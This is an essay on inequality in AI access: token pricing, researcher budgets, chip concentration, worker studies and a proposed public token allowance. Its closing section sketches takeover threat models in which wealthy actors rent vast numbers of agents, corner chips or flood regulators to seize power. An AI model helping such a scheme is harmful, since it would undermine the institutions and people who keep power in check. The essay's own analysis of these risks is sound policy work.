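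Even if prices fall only 5-fold a year, work that costs $100 today would cost 80 cents in three years. Most of what AI can do now should therefore become affordable to nearly anyone with a phone and an internet connection.

### Why spending rises anyway

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, so the cost of a job has two parts:

cost of a task = price per token × number of tokens

A chatbot might answer a question in a few hundred tokens. An agent that rewrites a program has to plan, run tests, read the errors and try again, which can take millions of tokens. If the price per token fell by 90% but the agent used 200 times as many tokens as the chatbot, each task would cost 20 times as much. Customers may still be glad to pay, because no AI could do the task before.

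Epoch AI gives a technical reason to expect this to continue. Reinforcement learning lets models do harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the user pays for those steps every time. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the improvement in the best scores came from models that cost more to run.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power had become worth using for more purposes. Companies likewise run more agents and automate more of their work as tokens get cheaper.

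### $20 a month and $2,400 a day

OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of AI anywhere. In late March 2026, the median researcher used $14 worth a day, according to an article on the company's figures by the venture capitalist Tunguz. OpenAI put the amount at more than $600 by mid-August and at $2,400 in its November report. Udinmwen reports that some top researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. These amounts are based on the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

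A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day for 21 days a month uses $50,400 a month, which is 2,520 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a subscription can include more than $20 of use at list prices. If it included $200 of use, the researcher would still use 252 times as much.

Ordinary subscribers do reach their usage limits. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly losing access for hours or even days. A $100 plan would give five times as much usage, but O'Malley would have to give up other things to pay for it.

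Falling prices increase the amount of AI work both people can buy by the same factor. The table below shows how much each could buy if prices fell 13-fold a year and neither person changed their monthly spending. One unit is the amount of AI work that $20 buys today.

| | $20 a month | $50,400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 2,520 |
| After 1 year | 13 | about 33,000 |
| After 2 years | 169 | about 426,000 |
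| After 3 years | 2,197 | about 5.5 million |

After three years the subscriber can afford almost as much as the researcher uses today, but the researcher is still 2,520 times ahead. A smaller budget therefore works like a lag:

years of waiting = log (cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log (yearly fall in price)

Someone with a thirteenth of the money has to wait a year. The subscriber has to wait slightly over three years, or a little over two if the plan includes usage worth ten times its price. The real waits would probably be longer, since prices fall more slowly as a capability ages.

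Like a lag in getting new models, this wait matters most in contests, where the harm depends on how quickly extra spending stops being useful. A tenant in a simple eviction case may gain a lot from the first hour of AI legal research and almost nothing from the hundredth, so a landlord with a huge budget has only a small advantage. But in a search for software flaws or new training methods, extra spending can stay useful for much longer, because even the millionth attempt may find something.

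### Who uses AI now

Most people who use AI pay nothing. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (July 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, so about 94% of users were on the free version. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information. Only a small fraction of paying users ran coding agents.

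Use of generative AI still depends on where people live. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25% of working-age people in the Global North, its term for richer countries, used generative AI, compared with 14% in the Global South. The estimates come from anonymous data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. That adjustment makes them less certain for countries with few Microsoft users.

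The Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* says that almost every smartphone in the world can be used to ask a free chatbot several questions a day. But about 1.7 billion mobile phones have no active internet service, and roughly a billion people depend on them. The price of AI itself now hardly matters for these people, who could use a chatbot by text message but may be put off by the charge for each message.

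Language can also affect the price. In an essay for Asia Times, the investor Nilesh Jasani writes that text in non-Latin scripts takes two to six times as many tokens as the same text in English. A programmer in Cairo who asks a question in Arabic would then pay more for an equivalent answer than one in California who asks in English.

### Who owns the chips

A few companies make and own most of the hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control most AI computing capacity, though they rent much of it to others, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

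The largest cloud companies are still buying most of the new chips. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that they bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, or 56%. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers bought the rest. The largest buyers are also designing their own chips, so Nvidia could lose its dominance without computing power becoming more widely owned.

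Developers' spending has grown just as quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The split between countries is even more unequal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for all other countries.

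When chips are scarce, developers may ration access instead of raising prices. Jasani argues that companies with long contracts get their computing power first, while everyone else has to wait and gets shorter answers. Price statistics don't reflect these limits, and a low price doesn't help a customer who has reached one. But Jasani also claims that AI is the first major modern technology to concentrate capability instead of spreading it, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of millions of free users and a 13-fold yearly fall in prices.

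### Do the best workers gain most?

If AI helps weaker workers most, wide access could reduce inequality even while some people have much larger budgets. Early evidence suggested that weaker workers do benefit most. In 2023 the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company, some of whom had an AI that suggested replies. Staff with the AI resolved 14% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. The AI was trained on many past conversations, so its suggestions could spread the best workers' methods to others.

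An agent requires more of its user than that assistant did, because the user has to decide what the agent should do, break a large job into parts and notice when the result is wrong. In a 2025 study of Cursor, a programming tool, the economist Suproteem Sarkar found that organisations completed about 39% more code changes after Cursor's agent became the default. Experienced programmers accepted the agent's work more often than beginners did, perhaps because they gave it better instructions.

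In an experiment in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI adviser and found no clear benefit on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while those who had been struggling did worse. Both groups got the same kind of general advice, so the difference may have come from their judgement about which suggestions to follow, or from how hard their problems were to solve.

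The evidence that agents widen differences between workers is thin and may soon be out of date. Better agents could plan and check the work themselves, which would help beginners catch up. None of these studies measured what happens when one worker has a much larger AI budget than another. In practice, skilled people at rich companies often have larger budgets as well.

### Altman's hope and the token divide

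Altman's hope of making AI "too cheap to meter" rests partly on automating AI research. OpenAI argues in its September report on its research that this could lower the cost of advanced intelligence for people around the world. How much everyone else gained would depend on how soon and how freely OpenAI sold what it developed.

In an August interview, Altman warned that a few people or companies might end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He said the right approach was for people to "deeply control the future". He thought fear of AI escaping human control might itself lead to concentrated power, because frightened people would trade too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a criticism of Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous models.

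Altman identified a real danger, since restricting a model gives power to whoever chooses its users. The same danger applies to his own company, OpenAI, which released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed.

Altman also predicted the greatest boom in new small businesses ever, but admitted that society was taking longer to adapt to AI than he had expected. A small firm could use AI for work it could never afford to hire people for, but its larger competitors could use the same AI and pay for much more of it.

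Wheeler (2026), in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access to "intelligence itself". Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, published the article through the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Lower prices do not change the ratio between the budgets of the $20 subscriber and the OpenAI researcher, which supports the warning. It is less clear how often that ratio matters. Many people would benefit more from their first $20 of AI than a large company would from its next $1 million, so cheap access could make their lives much more equal even as the difference in spending grew.

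### A public minimum

*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of tokens that every American could spend on any certified model. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy the tokens in bulk from certified providers. The money could come from a charge on the largest AI developers' revenue, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises telephone and broadband connections.

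Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, imagines a taqueria owner in Laredo called Maria. Her landlord has used AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer has used it to reject a claim, but her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. With a public allowance of AI use, she could get proper legal help. Frazier cites research in which law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers 75% of the time, which suggests that the help could be very good.

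Altman has suggested something similar, called "Universal Basic Compute", in which every citizen would get a monthly share of a future OpenAI model. Frazier objects that this would leave one private company in control. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has proposed distributing advanced AI through an auction, which would not guarantee anyone a share. Frazier's version is better than both because people could move their allowance to another provider.

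An allowance worth $20 a month for about 340 million Americans would cost around $82 billion a year before any bulk discount. The Universal Service Fund spends only about $8 billion a year, so even if Congress redirected all of it from telephones and broadband, each person would get about $2 a month. Most of the money would have to come from the developers, who might pass the cost on to their customers.

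The supply of chips is another limit. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run worldwide if they used cheap models. That is fewer than one for every four people. If the government bought many tokens during a shortage, it might mostly raise prices or take computing power from other users.

The government would also decide which providers to certify, and could use that power to exclude a developer it disliked or demand records of what users asked. Frazier's plan would therefore need a published standard and an independent body to apply it. An American allowance would not help people in other countries or Americans without a device to use it on.

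A guaranteed minimum of AI access is still a good idea for services where people need only a limited amount of help. It would do much less for people whose work had lost its value, unless they could sell their share of that access.

### Could money alone cause a catastrophe?

Money buys more copies of a model that others can use too, which is a much weaker advantage than having a model nobody else has. A billionaire who wanted to take over a country could rent a vast number of AI agents, but so could the country's government, its other billionaires and foreign states. The developer could also notice the plot and close the account.

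Buying most of the world's chips would be more dangerous, because others could not then match the buyer at any price. But that share would be hard to maintain. New AI computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the total stock grew at that rate, someone who owned half of it and stopped buying would own an eighth after 18 months. To keep half, the owner would have to keep outspending several of the world's richest companies, probably with income from AI itself.

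Being left out could be catastrophic in a different way if hospitals, employers or governments stopped serving people who had no AI. Missing a new benefit does not by itself make people worse off than before. About a billion people have no internet connection, which is more than a tenth of humanity and enough people to meet the number in Grey and Segerie's threshold.

Unequal budgets are more dangerous when they strengthen another advantage. A developer that gives its researchers almost unlimited AI, including models nobody else has, may increase its lead over competitors. In cybersecurity, Jasani expects well-funded organisations to scan their systems constantly while poorer ones become easier targets. Even attackers with little money can use open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 to write attacks, but a small hospital may be unable to afford to continually find and repair flaws in its own systems.

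Large budgets could also weaken the institutions that are supposed to limit power. A company could have thousands of AI agents write legal arguments, search for loopholes and prepare responses to every proposed regulation. A regulator with twenty staff and a basic AI subscription would struggle to read all of this material, let alone check it. That could leave the regulator less able to stop a later takeover.

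Helping such institutions would cost far less than helping everyone. A $20 public minimum would cost $82 billion. One per cent of that would buy 1,000 courts, regulators and local governments about $800,000 of AI each a year, more than the median OpenAI researcher uses now.
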